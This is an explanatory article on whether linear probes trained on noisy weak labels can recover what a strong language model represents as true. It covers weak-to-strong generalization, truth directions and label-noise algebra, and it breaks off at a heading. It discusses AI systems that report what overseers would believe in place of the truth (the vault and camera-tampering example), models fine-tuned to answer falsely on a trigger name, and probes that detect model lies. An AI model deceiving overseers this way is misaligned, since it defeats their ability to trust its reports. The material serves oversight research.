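# Can a linear probe trained on noisy labels recover what a strong language model knows to be true?

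## What a probe trained on weak labels is meant to do

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of an input from a neural network's internal activations. Researchers use probes on language models to test, among other things, whether the activations separate true statements from false ones. Training a probe requires examples labelled by someone who can tell right answers from wrong ones. When the model is better at the task than the labeller, some labels will be wrong, and nobody available can tell which. One proposal is to train the probe on those labels anyway. If the model already encodes the correct answers, the labels may only need to be accurate enough for training to find that encoding, and the probe may then be right even where the labeller was wrong.

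Suppose a labeller marks 1,000 science items "correct" or "incorrect". Each item is a question with one proposed answer ("Which gas do plants take in for photosynthesis? Carbon dioxide"), and half of the proposed answers are correct. The labeller marks 800 items correctly. A more capable language model processes the same items, and a researcher trains a probe on that model's internal numbers to predict the labeller's marks. On new questions, a probe that only reproduces the labeller's judgement will be right about 80% of the time. If the probe is right 90% of the time, the extra ten points came from the stronger model's internal numbers, because the labeller's judgement is only about 80% accurate.

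The labeller in this example is the *weak supervisor*, which can be a person or a smaller model. The marks are *weak labels*, the more capable model is the *strong model*, and whatever learns from the weak labels is the *student*.

### Activations, probes and fine-tuning

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. For every token it keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, and each layer adds its output to that vector. Researchers call the vector at a given layer and token the model's *activations* there. Its length depends on the model. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) uses vectors of 4,096 numbers for Llama-3.1-8B and 5,120 for Qwen2.5-32B. A researcher can get a single vector for each science item by picking a layer and taking the vector at the last token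 or, as Tsatsos does, averaging over the last eight tokens.

The probe multiplies each number in the vector x by a weight, sums the products and adds an offset:

score = w · x + b

A positive score means "correct" and a negative one "incorrect". The vector w is a direction in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and the probe divides that space with a flat boundary at right angles to w. Only movement along w changes the score, so nothing else the model encodes affects it. There are several ways to choose w. Logistic regression adjusts w and b until the scores predict the labels as well as they can. A *difference-in-means probe*, also called a mass-mean probe, sets w to the average activation of the items marked correct minus the average of those marked incorrect. Two classes are *linearly separable* when a flat boundary divides them on new items as well as on those used to fit it.

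Probes of this kind go back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), in which Alain and Bengio used them to take measurements at many points in image classifiers without changing the networks. In one network, ResNet-50, a probe on the raw image got 99% of its classifications wrong, and a probe on the last block of layers got 31% wrong. No layer can add information about the image, so the improvement came from the form the information took. The paper illustrates this with a photograph of a lion next to a hexadecimal dump of the image file. The dump holds at least as much information, but the lion is far easier to recognize in the photograph. A failed linear probe is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks some piece of knowledge, because the model may well hold it in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

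The main alternative to a probe is *fine-tuning*, further training that changes the model's own weights. A linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B has 4,097 adjustable numbers and can only choose among directions that the model has already formed, whereas fine-tuning can adjust billions of numbers and build new directions, including ones that copy the supervisor. Probes also take little extra compute to run, because the model already computes its activations when it processes a text. Google DeepMind uses them for that reason in its Gemini models to flag requests for help with cyberattacks, as Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*.

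### The weak-to-strong experiment

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) introduced the practice of training a strong model on a weaker model's labels to study how people could supervise models more capable than themselves. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, they used a small model in place of the human supervisor. They fine-tuned it on correct labels for half of a dataset and used its predictions on the other half as weak labels. They then fine-tuned a much larger model from the GPT-4 family, the student, on the weak labels. To measure what the large model could do with good supervision, they also fine-tuned it separately on correct labels; this score is the *ceiling*. They ran the procedure on 22 language datasets, on chess puzzles, and on the comparisons of chatbot replies that OpenAI used in training ChatGPT. One of the language datasets was SciQ, a set of science questions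 that they split into question-and-answer pairs like those in the example above. The student beat its supervisor on almost every task. On the language tasks, a GPT-4 student with a GPT-2-level supervisor typically closed about half of the gap between the supervisor's score and the ceiling, whereas on the chatbot comparisons students usually closed about a tenth. When they repeated some of the language tasks with linear probes instead of fine-tuning, accuracy was lower but the pattern was similar.

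The measure behind "half of the distance" is the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

PGR = (student score − weak score) / (ceiling − weak score)

If the supervisor scores 60, the student scores 70 and the ceiling is 80, PGR is 10/20, or 0.5. A student that matches its supervisor gets 0, and one that does as well as it would have with correct labels gets 1. A student that does worse than its supervisor gets a negative number.

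The ceiling depends on the method. For a probe, it is the score of a probe trained on correct labels, so even at a PGR of 1 the strong model may still contain much more information than any linear probe can read. PGR also becomes erratic when the supervisor's score is close to the ceiling. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, adapted PGR to AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true item scores above a randomly chosen false one (0.5 is guessing, and 0 is a perfect reversal). On their dataset about capital cities, the weak score was 0.89 and the ceiling was 0.93. A logistic regression probe there got a PGR of −0.93, although it scored only about 0.04 below the weak score.

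PGR remains the usual measure. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used it at Anthropic on a dataset of chat preferences, with a small Qwen model as the student. Two of them spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached 0.23. A team of AI agents then reached 0.97 in five days. When the researchers tried one of the agents' better methods on a production-scale model, the gain was half a point, which was within the noise. High scores on small models may therefore be weak evidence of how well a method works on large ones.

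### The correct answer or the supervisor's answer

Weak labels are mostly correct answers to the questions, but they also record the supervisor's answers exactly. A student trained on them can learn to answer correctly or to reproduce the supervisor's answers, including the mistakes.

The standard version of this problem comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), in which an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible course of action, and people approve the courses whose predicted footage looks good. Some of these would let a thief swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the footage would still look fine. To predict that footage correctly, the system must somehow represent the tampering. The designers therefore add a component, the reporter, and train it on human answers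 to questions such as whether the diamond is still there. One possible reporter, the *direct translator*, converts the system's internal state into what a person should believe about the diamond. Another, the *human simulator*, predicts what a person would believe after watching the video. Their answers differ only when the tampering is good enough to fool people, which is when the designers need the reporter.

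With flawless labels, the direct translator and the human simulator fit the training data equally well. Any mistake in the labels makes the human simulator fit better, because it reproduces the mistake. In the science example, a student that always gives the correct answer agrees with 800 of the 1,000 marks, while a perfect simulation of the labeller agrees with all 1,000, and training rewards agreement with the marks. Christiano and colleagues suggest, as a rough guide, that if 10,000 examples are enough to learn the direct translator, it can survive an error rate well below one in 10,000, which is far lower than the 20% in this example.

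The probe may still work, because the argument about vaults concerns the worst case, in which the student can simulate the supervisor, including its mistakes. A linear probe can do so only if some direction in the strong model's activations predicts those mistakes. Such a direction may well exist for *systematic errors*, which follow from something in the question, but not for random ones. Similarly, Burns and colleagues expect that a student fine-tuned simply to fit the weak labels would, given unlimited data, end up imitating its supervisor, with a PGR of zero. They attribute part of their better results to finite data and short training.

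They also warn that their experiments may overstate how well the method works. GPT-4's training did not particularly encourage it to represent the mistakes of a much smaller language model, but it strongly encouraged it to represent what people say and think, since people wrote the text. A human supervisor may therefore be much easier to simulate than the small models used in the experiments. The training text also very likely contains questions like those in SciQ in some form, with their answers, and knowledge that no person has ever written down could be harder to draw out.

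### What has to hold for the probe to work

The hope rests on three separate claims, and any one of them can fail while the others stand.

A linear probe can recover the correct answer only if the strong model encodes it linearly, which the model might not do even if it answers every question correctly. For example, if the true items sat in two opposite corners of a square and the false items in the other two, the activations would determine the answer, but a linear probe would fail because no straight line could separate true from false. It is easier to make the opposite mistake and treat a perfect fit to the training labels as evidence that the model encodes the answer. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a flat boundary can almost always separate 1,000 points according to any set of labels, even random ones. In the science example, a probe that fitted every training label would also have fitted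 the labeller's 200 mistakes. Alain and Bengio worried about probes with too many inputs for this reason. The evidence has to come from items the probe was not trained on.

Even if a probe trained on correct labels would reveal the direction, the faulty labels must also be good enough to find it. This depends on more than the number of wrong labels, since a linear student inherits only the errors it can represent, as Li and Cai (2026) show in *Accuracy Is Not Value*. It also depends on which other features of the activations fit the labels and how strongly those features show, which researchers call their *salience*. One measure of salience is the share of the activations' variance that a feature explains. When two features fit the weak labels about equally well, training is likely to favour the more salient one.

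Finally, the direction has to track truth itself, not something that usually agrees with it. Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt named Alice and wrongly when it named Bob, and then trained probes on the Alice prompts. The labels for those prompts match both the correct answer and what the model is about to output equally well. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) raises the possibility that a truth probe tracks how coherent or how likely a statement is. Accuracy on an ordinary test cannot rule out these alternatives. If the popular answer is right for 95% of the test questions, a probe that reads popularity can score 95%. A *truth direction* separates true statements from false ones, while a *belief direction* separates what some person or group holds true from what they hold false. Distinguishing the two requires questions on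 which the truth differs from what that person or group believes.

### True, represented as true, and believed

Talk about "what the model knows" tends to conflate what is true, what the model represents as true, and what people believe. For example, many people believe the false statement that summer comes when the Earth is nearest the Sun. A capable language model very probably represents it as false, in the sense that its activations contain the information needed to reject it. A probe that beats its supervisor would have to classify the statement as false, despite the popular belief. On an obscure date or an open scientific question, the model may itself be wrong, and then a probe that reads its representation perfectly will give the wrong answer. Burns and colleagues distinguish honesty, which is reporting what one believes, from truthfulness, which is reporting what is true, and a probe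 can at best provide the first.

It is hard to determine what a model represents as true without relying on the probe. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) offers a workable substitute, the model's "default belief", which is the stance it takes consistently as an ordinary helpful assistant with no incentive to lie. The study tests for this by asking each question five times and checking whether the answers agree. It then drops every question on which the model's answer differs from the accepted one. Dropping them is sensible for the study's purpose of catching a model when it contradicts something it demonstrably gets right, but it removes exactly the cases in which the truth differs from what the model represents as true.

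The model may also have no stance on a statement. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) makes this point about statements on things absent from the training data, contested claims and underspecified ones. A probe with two outputs must still call each of them true or false, and may do so with high confidence. The paper also observes that the labels in these experiments follow human knowledge, so a probe may learn the labellers' choices and miss the model's own representation. This applies to the "correct" labels used to set the ceiling as much as to weak ones. If the accepted answer is mistaken, a probe that had found the truth would be marked wrong.

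## Testing whether a model separates true from false linearly

Researchers can test whether a strong model encodes correct answers linearly by training a probe on correctly labeled statements whose truth is undisputed. The test doesn't require weak labels because linear encoding is a property of the model. If the probe can't separate true statements from false ones on topics it wasn't trained on, a probe trained on faulty labels is unlikely to succeed. If it can, its score is the upper limit for probes on that task, though fine-tuning may have a higher limit.

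### Running the test

Most versions of the test follow *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023). The statements are short and uncontroversial, such as "The city of Baghdad is in China", and easy enough that the model very likely gets them right. Half of them are true. The wording must not reveal which ones. For false statements about cities, Marks and Tegmark chose each wrong country about as often as it appeared in the true statements, so that sentences ending in "China" were not mostly false. Covering many topics also helps. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024), which used more than 40 datasets, the variety of the training data mattered more than the number of examples.

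The probe usually reads the activations at the end of the statement, because a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it. The final full stop is a better place to read them than the last word. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) compared the two on pairs such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". With the full stop, both sentences end in the same token, so the AUROC before the first layer is exactly 0.5. Without it, the AUROC there averaged 0.534 across six models, because the answer words themselves affected the score.

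The best layer to probe depends on the kind of statement. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained a separate probe at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Probes for simple statements about cities were nearly perfect by layer 8, while probes for arithmetic became accurate only in much later layers. But trying every layer and reporting the best one inflates the score. Vicidomini measured this inflation in a small Qwen model by randomly swapping "true" and "false" within 45 pairs and repeating the search across layers 200 times. The best layer's AUROC averaged 0.588 even with these meaningless labels, compared with 0.938 with the correct ones.

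The researcher then fits a probe to the activations x. Logistic regression turns the score into a probability,

P(true | x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · x + b))

and maximizes the probability of the correct labels. The difference-in-means probe needs no such search:

w = μ_true − μ_false

b = −w · (μ_true + μ_false) / 2

Here μ_true and μ_false are the average activations of the true and the false statements, and the offset b puts the boundary halfway between these two averages.

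The last step is to score the probe on topics and sentence forms that the training data left out. A random split of one dataset is too easy, because a probe trained on cities could learn only how closely a city and a country are associated and still pass the test on the dataset's other cities. Success on new topics doesn't guarantee success on new tasks. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) and *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) both report failures on new tasks.

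### Why a perfect fit to the training data proves nothing

A probe can fit even random labels if the activations have enough dimensions, and a short calculation shows how many statements it can fit. In d dimensions it has d + 1 adjustable numbers. Take d + 1 training statements and label each one +1 or −1 in any way at all. To fit the labels exactly, the probe has to satisfy

w · x_i + b = y_i, for i = 1, …, d + 1

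These are d + 1 linear equations in d + 1 unknowns. They have a solution whenever the points are in general position, meaning that no three lie on a line, no four on a plane, and so on. Activations from different statements are almost always in general position, so in 4,096 dimensions the equations can be solved for almost any 4,000 statements. Poulis and colleagues trained their cities probe on only 1,116.

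Adding data removes the problem only slowly. With 8,194 statements, twice its number of parameters, a linear probe can still perfectly fit exactly half of all possible labellings.

A small set of new statements is enough to identify a worthless probe. Poulis and colleagues held out 478 for testing, so a probe no better than chance would rarely score above 55%.

### The Geometry of Truth

Earlier researchers had trained probes to detect truth, but those probes often failed in basic ways, for instance on sentences containing "not". Marks and Tegmark wanted to know whether the probes had found truth or something correlated with it in the training data. They studied Meta's LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Their own datasets covered the locations of cities, the meanings of Spanish words and comparisons of numbers ("Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four"). They added negated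 versions of the city and Spanish statements, and joined pairs of city statements with "and" or "or". They also tested on messier datasets from earlier work, including about 32,000 factual claims from CounterFact.

To find the relevant activations, they gave the model two labelled examples followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:", and recorded how strongly it favoured "TRUE" over "FALSE". They then ran the same prompt with Toronto in place of Chicago, and copied individual activations from that run into the Chicago run to see which ones pushed the answer towards "TRUE". The activations that did so were at the city's name, the end of the statement, including its full stop, and the end of the prompt, where the model was about to answer. They used activations from the end of the statement in the rest of their work, taking them from layer 15 in the 13-billion-parameter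 model.

Next, Marks and Tegmark plotted the activations along the two directions in which the activations varied most, which can be found without labels. In the two larger models, true and false statements formed visibly separate clusters, so truth was highly salient in these datasets. It may be much less salient in ordinary text, because they had built each dataset to vary in little besides truth.

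The plots also changed with model size. In the smallest model, number comparisons clustered by surface features such as the presence of the word "eighty". In the 13-billion-parameter model, true "larger than" statements lay on one side of the false ones and true "smaller than" statements on the opposite side. In the 70-billion-parameter model, true statements of both kinds lay on the same side. Probes also transferred better as models grew. In the two larger models, a probe trained only on number comparisons classified more than 95% of the Spanish translations correctly. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) later found the same tendency in other models. Some lacked a consistent truth direction, and more capable models had stronger ones. This is encouraging for weak supervision, where the model is by definition more capable than its supervisor.

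The probes might be detecting how probable the text is, since true sentences are often more common than false ones. Marks and Tegmark tested this with 10,000 snippets of text that stated no facts, each ending in either the most likely next token or the hundredth most likely. A probe trained to tell these apart did well on Spanish translations, where probability and truth are strongly correlated (0.95), but did worse than chance on datasets where false statements tend to be more probable. For example, the model's most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in" is France, which makes the sentence false. Probes trained on true and false statements did much better across the datasets, so they must have used something besides the probability of the text.

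Finally, they tested whether the model used these directions. They shifted the activations of a false statement along the probe's direction, by the distance between the average false statement and the average true one, and asked the model for a verdict. They measured the effect as

effect = (D_shifted − D_false) / (D_true − D_false)

where D is the average probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE". An effect of 0 means that nothing changed, and at 1 the model calls false statements true as confidently as it does real true ones. They also ran the reverse experiment on true statements. All the statements concerned Spanish words, which none of the probes had seen in training.

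| Training data | Probe | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Difference-in-means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negations | Difference-in-means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
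| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference-in-means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

A direction learned from cities thus changed how the model classified statements about Spanish vocabulary. But the direction in the bottom row, which had nothing to do with truth, also had a large effect, perhaps because truth and probability are so closely correlated in the Spanish statements. Repeating the experiment on negated statements, where truth and probability conflict, would have been a harder test. The study also can't distinguish truth from common belief, as Marks and Tegmark acknowledge, because nearly everyone who knows the subject accepts their true statements.

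### Why the two probes can disagree

Logistic regression and difference-in-means classified the Spanish statements about equally well, but the directions they found had very different effects in the 13-billion-parameter model. Marks and Tegmark attribute this difference to interference from other features.

Suppose that activations have only two dimensions. Truth contributes (1, 0) to a true statement and (−1, 0) to a false one. An unrelated feature contributes (3, 4) if the statement is about Europe and (−3, −4) if it isn't. True statements then lie at (4, 4) and (−2, −4), and false ones at (2, 4) and (−4, −4). The difference between the two averages is (2, 0), which points exactly along the truth direction. Used as a classifier, it labels (2, 4) true and (−2, −4) false, so it gets only half the statements right, no better than chance. Logistic regression moves towards (0.8, −0.6), which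 is at right angles to the Europe feature, so that feature doesn't affect the classification. It gets all four statements right, but its direction is about 37 degrees away from the truth direction.

It is possible to get the best of both by correcting the difference in means for the way the other features vary:

w = Σ⁻¹ (μ_true − μ_false)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations within each class. With unlimited data and normally distributed classes that share the same Σ, this gives the same direction as logistic regression. Marks and Tegmark apply the correction only when the test statements come from the same dataset as the training statements. On a new topic, the other features may vary differently, and a correction fitted to the old topic could make the probe less accurate.

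### Whether one direction is enough

Probes trained on affirmative statements often fail on negated ones, and in 2024 Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal*, explained why. Let t_A be the difference in means for affirmative statements and t_N the one for negated statements. Each is a mixture of two directions:

t_G = (t_A + t_N) / 2

t_P = (t_A − t_N) / 2

Movement along t_G means "true" whether or not the sentence contains "not". Movement along t_P means "true" in an affirmative sentence and "false" in a negated one. A probe trained on affirmative statements uses w = t_A = t_G + t_P. On negated statements, its average score for the true ones exceeds its average for the false ones by

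t_A · t_N = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

If t_P is longer than t_G, the probe systematically scores false negated statements above true ones. In Vicidomini's results for a small Qwen model, a probe trained on affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on other affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones, whereas t_G scored 0.954 on the negated ones.

Bürger and colleagues found this two-dimensional pattern in several models from the LLaMA and Gemma families. A classifier built on it detected lies a model told in 52 realistic scenarios with about 94% accuracy. In an online discussion of *Truth is Universal*, one of its authors conceded that t_G might itself be a combination of other features, which could stop occurring together in unfamiliar text.

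The second dimension may be only a stage in the model's processing. Bürger and colleagues studied only layer 12, whereas Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variance each direction explained at every layer. At layer 7, t_P explained about 38% and t_G only 9%. At layer 12, each explained about a third, and in deeper layers t_G explained more than t_P. When a probe trained on affirmative city statements was tested on negated ones, its AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10 but recovered in the middle layers.

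*LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) reports three directions in LLaMA-2, which track the truth of the statement, the truth of the statement without its "not", and the presence of "not". Three is the maximum because the averages of four kinds of statement (true or false, affirmative or negated) can differ in at most three dimensions. Since one of the directions tracks the truth of the whole statement, a linear probe can still separate true statements from false ones, but it needs negated statements in its training data and a layer deep enough for t_G to dominate.

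Other researchers have looked for several truth directions at once. Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, searched for sets of up to five mutually perpendicular directions with two properties. Adding any of them to a false statement's activations should make the model answer "Yes", and removing it from a true statement's should produce "No". They call the set of all mixtures with non-negative weights a cone,

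λ₁v₁ + … + λ_k v_k, with every λ_i ≥ 0

and they tested 64 random mixtures from each cone. In Qwen2.5-7B, mixtures of five directions switched every answer. In Gemma-2-2B the rate fell from 100% with two directions to 27% with five.

These results concern changing a model's answers, and a direction that changes an answer need not separate true statements from false ones. The search selected directions that turned "Yes" into "No", which could include directions for agreeing or for producing the word "No". The cones also had little in common with the difference-in-means direction. In Gemma-2-9B, the first direction had a cosine similarity with it of 0.12 to 0.23, and the others had zero to about eight decimal places. Unrelated directions would not be so nearly orthogonal by chance, so the zeros probably come from the search procedure. Yu, Bulusu and colleagues themselves think truth may well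 be linearly separable.

Vicidomini uses a different kind of evidence to argue that truth takes up more dimensions when the model knows less. On familiar facts, the direction in which true and false versions of a sentence differed most had an AUROC of 0.938, and a logistic regression probe had 0.989. On a mixture of harder datasets, the two scores were 0.638 and 0.841. But a logistic regression probe also reads a single direction, so the gap shows that the most prominent direction is a poor choice on mixed material and that a better single direction was available.

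For some tasks, no direction separates true statements from false ones well. Poulis and colleagues tried statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five cities. Even a probe trained on statements of this form reached an AUROC of only about 0.75 on new ones, and most of the drop in AUROC came when the list grew from two cities to three. The model knew where the cities were, but it may not have counted them by the end of the sentence, or it may have held the result in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

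### How training could produce a truth direction

Language models learn by predicting the next token, which does not directly reward them for marking statements as true or false. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, suggest that doing so helps prediction because false statements tend to appear together. An article that calls the Moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to claim that the Earth is flat, so a model that represents the first claim as false can better predict the second.

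They tested the idea on a tiny transformer with one layer. Each training example had four tokens, a subject and its attribute followed by another subject and its attribute (France, Paris, Churchill, British). In a share ρ of the examples both attributes were correct, and in the rest both were random. If there are many possible attributes, knowing which kind of example it is looking at saves the model

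H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂ (1 − ρ)

bits when it predicts the last token. With ρ at 0.99 the saving is only 0.08 bits, but that was enough. The model memorized the correct pairs within about 1,000 training batches. A linear probe for truth began to work only much later, and quite suddenly, after about 7,500.

Ravfogel and colleagues also worked out the mechanism in a simplified version of this model. Given "France, Paris", the model adds a vector for the attribute it has memorized for France and subtracts a vector for the attribute in the input. The two cancel if they match, which leaves a shorter vector than if they differ. The model then rescales every vector to the same length, which enlarges whatever else the short vector contains. A linear probe can use that difference to separate the two cases, and they proved that no linear probe could do so without the rescaling.

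Llama-3-8B's behavior fits this explanation. When two false sentences came before a factual statement, the correct answer was about 4.5 times less probable than after two true ones. The evidence that falsehoods cluster in real text is weaker. In a collection of news articles, pairs of events marked as certainly not having happened appeared in the same article about twice as often as expected by chance, but an accurate report of two cancelled football matches would presumably count as such a pair. Ravfogel and colleagues present their mechanism as one possible explanation among others. In their mechanism, "true" means whatever attribute the training text most often gives a subject, and the signal comes from comparing a statement with the model's own prediction.

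### Truth or the model's own answer

If the signal comes from such a comparison, a truth probe may be detecting which answer the model is most likely to give. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) defend a general version of this view in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*. In their terms, an *answer basin* is the set of all continuations that lead to the same answer, and its *mass* is their total probability. If 70 of 100 sampled solutions to a problem end in 12 and the other 30 in 15, the masses are about 0.7 and 0.3. They hypothesize that activations at the end of an answer line up along a direction that tracks the mass of that answer's basin. A capable model usually gives the correct answer the most mass, so a probe trained on correctness could learn mass instead.

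They trained two sets of probes on accurately labelled pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. For the first set, the correct answer in each pair had more probability mass, and for the second, the wrong answer did. They tested both sets on the same new questions, using four models and three multiple-choice datasets. The baseline was to pick the answer whose text had the highest probability under the model. In all twelve combinations of model and dataset, the first set of probes beat this baseline and the second did worse than it.

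They also trained probes on pairs of wrong answers, labelled only by which had more mass. On ARC-Challenge, a set of four-choice science questions, such a probe on Qwen2.5-7B picked the correct answer 78% of the time, against 50% for the baseline. In an experiment on Gemma-3-4B, they added a direction meant to favour correct answers, but it favoured the wrong answer whenever that answer had more mass to begin with.

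The control with likely and unlikely text doesn't answer this objection. A model may assign high probability to the text "The city of Paris is not in France" and still, when asked whether the statement is true, put nearly all its probability on "false". Marks and Tegmark ruled out text probability as an explanation, but they chose statements that the models would mostly judge correctly, so the truth of a statement rarely differed from the answer a model would favor.

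However, the new experiments don't separate the two either. The questions on which a wrong answer has more mass are mostly ones the model gets wrong, so the model may well represent the answer labelled correct as false. A probe for what the model represents as true would then learn its direction backwards, just as a probe for mass would. The result with pairs of wrong answers could have a similar explanation, since the model may represent the wrong answer with more mass as closer to the truth.

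One result counts against the view that probes track only the probability mass a model gives each answer. Yu, Li and colleagues sampled 128 worked solutions per question from a Qwen model on school mathematics problems. They trained one probe on conflicting pairs, in which the correct answer appeared in about 26 of the 128 solutions on average and the wrong one in about 102. If this probe had tracked only mass, it would have learned to favour rare answers. On new questions it still chose the correct answer 71% of the time, compared with 79% for a probe trained on pairs in which the correct answer was the common one.

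To tell whether a probe tracks truth or the probability the model assigns to an answer, researchers need questions on which the model demonstrably has the right answer but puts most of its probability on a wrong one. They could ask each question twice, once normally and once with a prompt that leads the model to answer falsely, and measure the probabilities both times. A probe trained on the normal prompts would keep choosing the right answer under the misleading prompt if it tracked truth, and would switch if it tracked probability. The fine-tuned models of Mallen and colleagues, which answer wrongly whenever the prompt names Bob, already provide such questions, although the fine-tuning may have altered what the activations encode.

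A probe that measures how much probability a strong model assigns to an answer could still outperform a weak supervisor, because the model's preferred answers are often better than the supervisor's. But a researcher could get most of the same information by asking the model directly, and the probe would fail when the model gives an answer that it represents as false.

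## How label errors move a probe

Suppose the strong model has a truth direction, and a probe trained on correct labels finds it. If some labels are wrong, the probe may still find that direction, or it may turn towards whatever explains the mistakes. Random errors on 30% of the items do little damage, but errors on only 20% can ruin the probe if they all have the same cause. A little algebra on the difference-in-means probe shows why.

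### Random errors

Let half of the items be true, and let the labeller get each one wrong with probability η, whatever the item. Among the items marked "correct", a share 1 − η really are correct, so their average activation is

m_correct = (1 − η) μ_true + η μ_false

The items marked "incorrect" are mixed the other way round:

m_incorrect = η μ_true + (1 − η) μ_false

Subtracting gives the probe's direction:

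w = m_correct − m_incorrect = (1 − 2η)(μ_true − μ_false)

This vector points in the same direction as the one correct labels would give, but it is shorter. The midpoint between the two averages also stays the same, so on average the boundary doesn't move. At η = 0.5 the vector is zero, and above that it points in the opposite direction.

The errors make w less precise. Averages over a limited number of items contain random variation, which tilts w away from the truth direction. Wrong labels shrink the signal but leave this variation about as large as before. At η = 0.3 the signal shrinks to 0.4 of its length. Because the variation falls with the square root of the number of items, reaching the same precision takes about 6 times as many examples (1/0.4² = 6.25). For the science labeller the factor is 0.6, so if those 200 mistakes had fallen at random, the 1,000 marks would give about the same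 precision as 360 correct ones.

Errors may not be equally common among true and false items. Suppose the labeller accepts 40% of the wrong answers and never rejects a right one, which also gives 80% accuracy. The "correct" pile then holds 500 right answers and 200 wrong ones, and the "incorrect" pile holds 300 wrong ones. Both averages still lie on the line between μ_false and μ_true, so w keeps its direction and 5/7 of its length. But the boundary moves to about 36% of the way from the false average to the true one, so the probe will accept too many wrong answers, much as the labeller did. This shift doesn't affect AUROC, and a small set of reliable labels could correct it.

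Logistic regression has no such guarantee, as van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015) explain in *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise*. They build on Long and Servedio's proof that, on a specially constructed dataset, randomly flipping any fraction of the labels can make logistic regression and its relatives no better than guessing. The penalty for a misclassified item grows with its distance from the boundary, so a few mislabelled items far from the boundary can greatly change its direction. With 20% of the labels flipped on that dataset, a close relative of logistic regression got 21% of new items wrong on average. A classifier based on class averages got none wrong, even with 40% flipped.

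The example is contrived. It works only for a classifier without an offset b, and symmetry keeps logistic regression on the right direction if the true and false activations are normally distributed with the same covariance. A more practical worry is that logistic regression can fit individual labeling mistakes when the activations have thousands of dimensions. A strong penalty on the size of w prevents this, and van Rooyen and colleagues prove that, for balanced labels, the direction approaches the difference in means as the penalty grows. *Spectral Overfitting in Noisy Linear Probing of Pretrained Representations* (2026) studies a different restriction, limiting probes of image models to the directions along which the activations vary most. That could help only if the property of interest accounts for enough of the variation to be captured by those directions.

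### Errors that follow a feature

Now let the mistakes have a cause that shows in the activations. Each item is true (t = 1) or false (t = −1), and the labeller's answer to it is b, also 1 or −1. The activations carry both, along perpendicular axes u_t and u_b of length one:

x = s_t t u_t + s_b b u_b + noise

The strengths s_t and s_b measure how far each feature moves the activations. The label is b, which matches t with probability a, the labeller's accuracy. True and false items are again equally common.

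Among the items marked "correct", b is always 1, while t averages a − (1 − a) = 2a − 1. Among those marked "incorrect" both have the opposite sign. The difference in means is therefore

w = 2(2a − 1) s_t u_t + 2 s_b u_b

and an item's score, leaving out the noise and the common factor of 2, is

score = (2a − 1) s_t² t + s_b² b

Where the labeller is right, the two terms have the same sign. Where the labeller is wrong they have opposite signs, and the probe gives the right answer only if

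(2a − 1) s_t² > s_b²

When the labels are 80% accurate (a = 0.8), truth has to be at least 1/√0.6, or about 1.29, times as strong as the error-bearing feature. The minimum is 2.24 times at 60% accuracy and still 1.05 times at 95%. Truth has to be the stronger feature even when the labeller is excellent, because the labels always match b but match t only most of the time.

To give b a concrete value, suppose a labeller overlooks the word "not" and 20% of the statements are negated. Every negated statement then gets the wrong label, and the labels exactly follow t_P, the direction that means "true" in an affirmative sentence and "false" in a negated one. Measurements by Poulis and colleagues in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct give a rough idea of how a difference-in-means probe would perform. If shares of variance can stand in for squared strengths, t_G has to explain at least 1.67 times as much variance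 as t_P for the probe to give the right answers. It explained far less than t_P at layer 7 and only about as much at layer 12, so a probe at either layer would mostly repeat the labeller's mistakes. Only a deeper layer could give the right answers. A researcher who picked the layer where the probe best fitted the labels could easily pick one where t_P dominates.

Some predictable labelling errors do not change the direction a linear probe learns. Suppose the labeller gets all the longest questions wrong. The activations surely encode length, but if long questions are marked "correct" as often as "incorrect", length alone does not predict the label. To reproduce the errors, the probe would need a direction that combines length with truth, as t_P combines negation with truth. If the model has no such direction, these errors only shorten w, as random errors do.

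Random flips on top of the systematic errors don't change the condition, because they shrink the labels' agreement with t and with b by the same factor, 1 − 2η, which cancels.

### Why more labels can hurt

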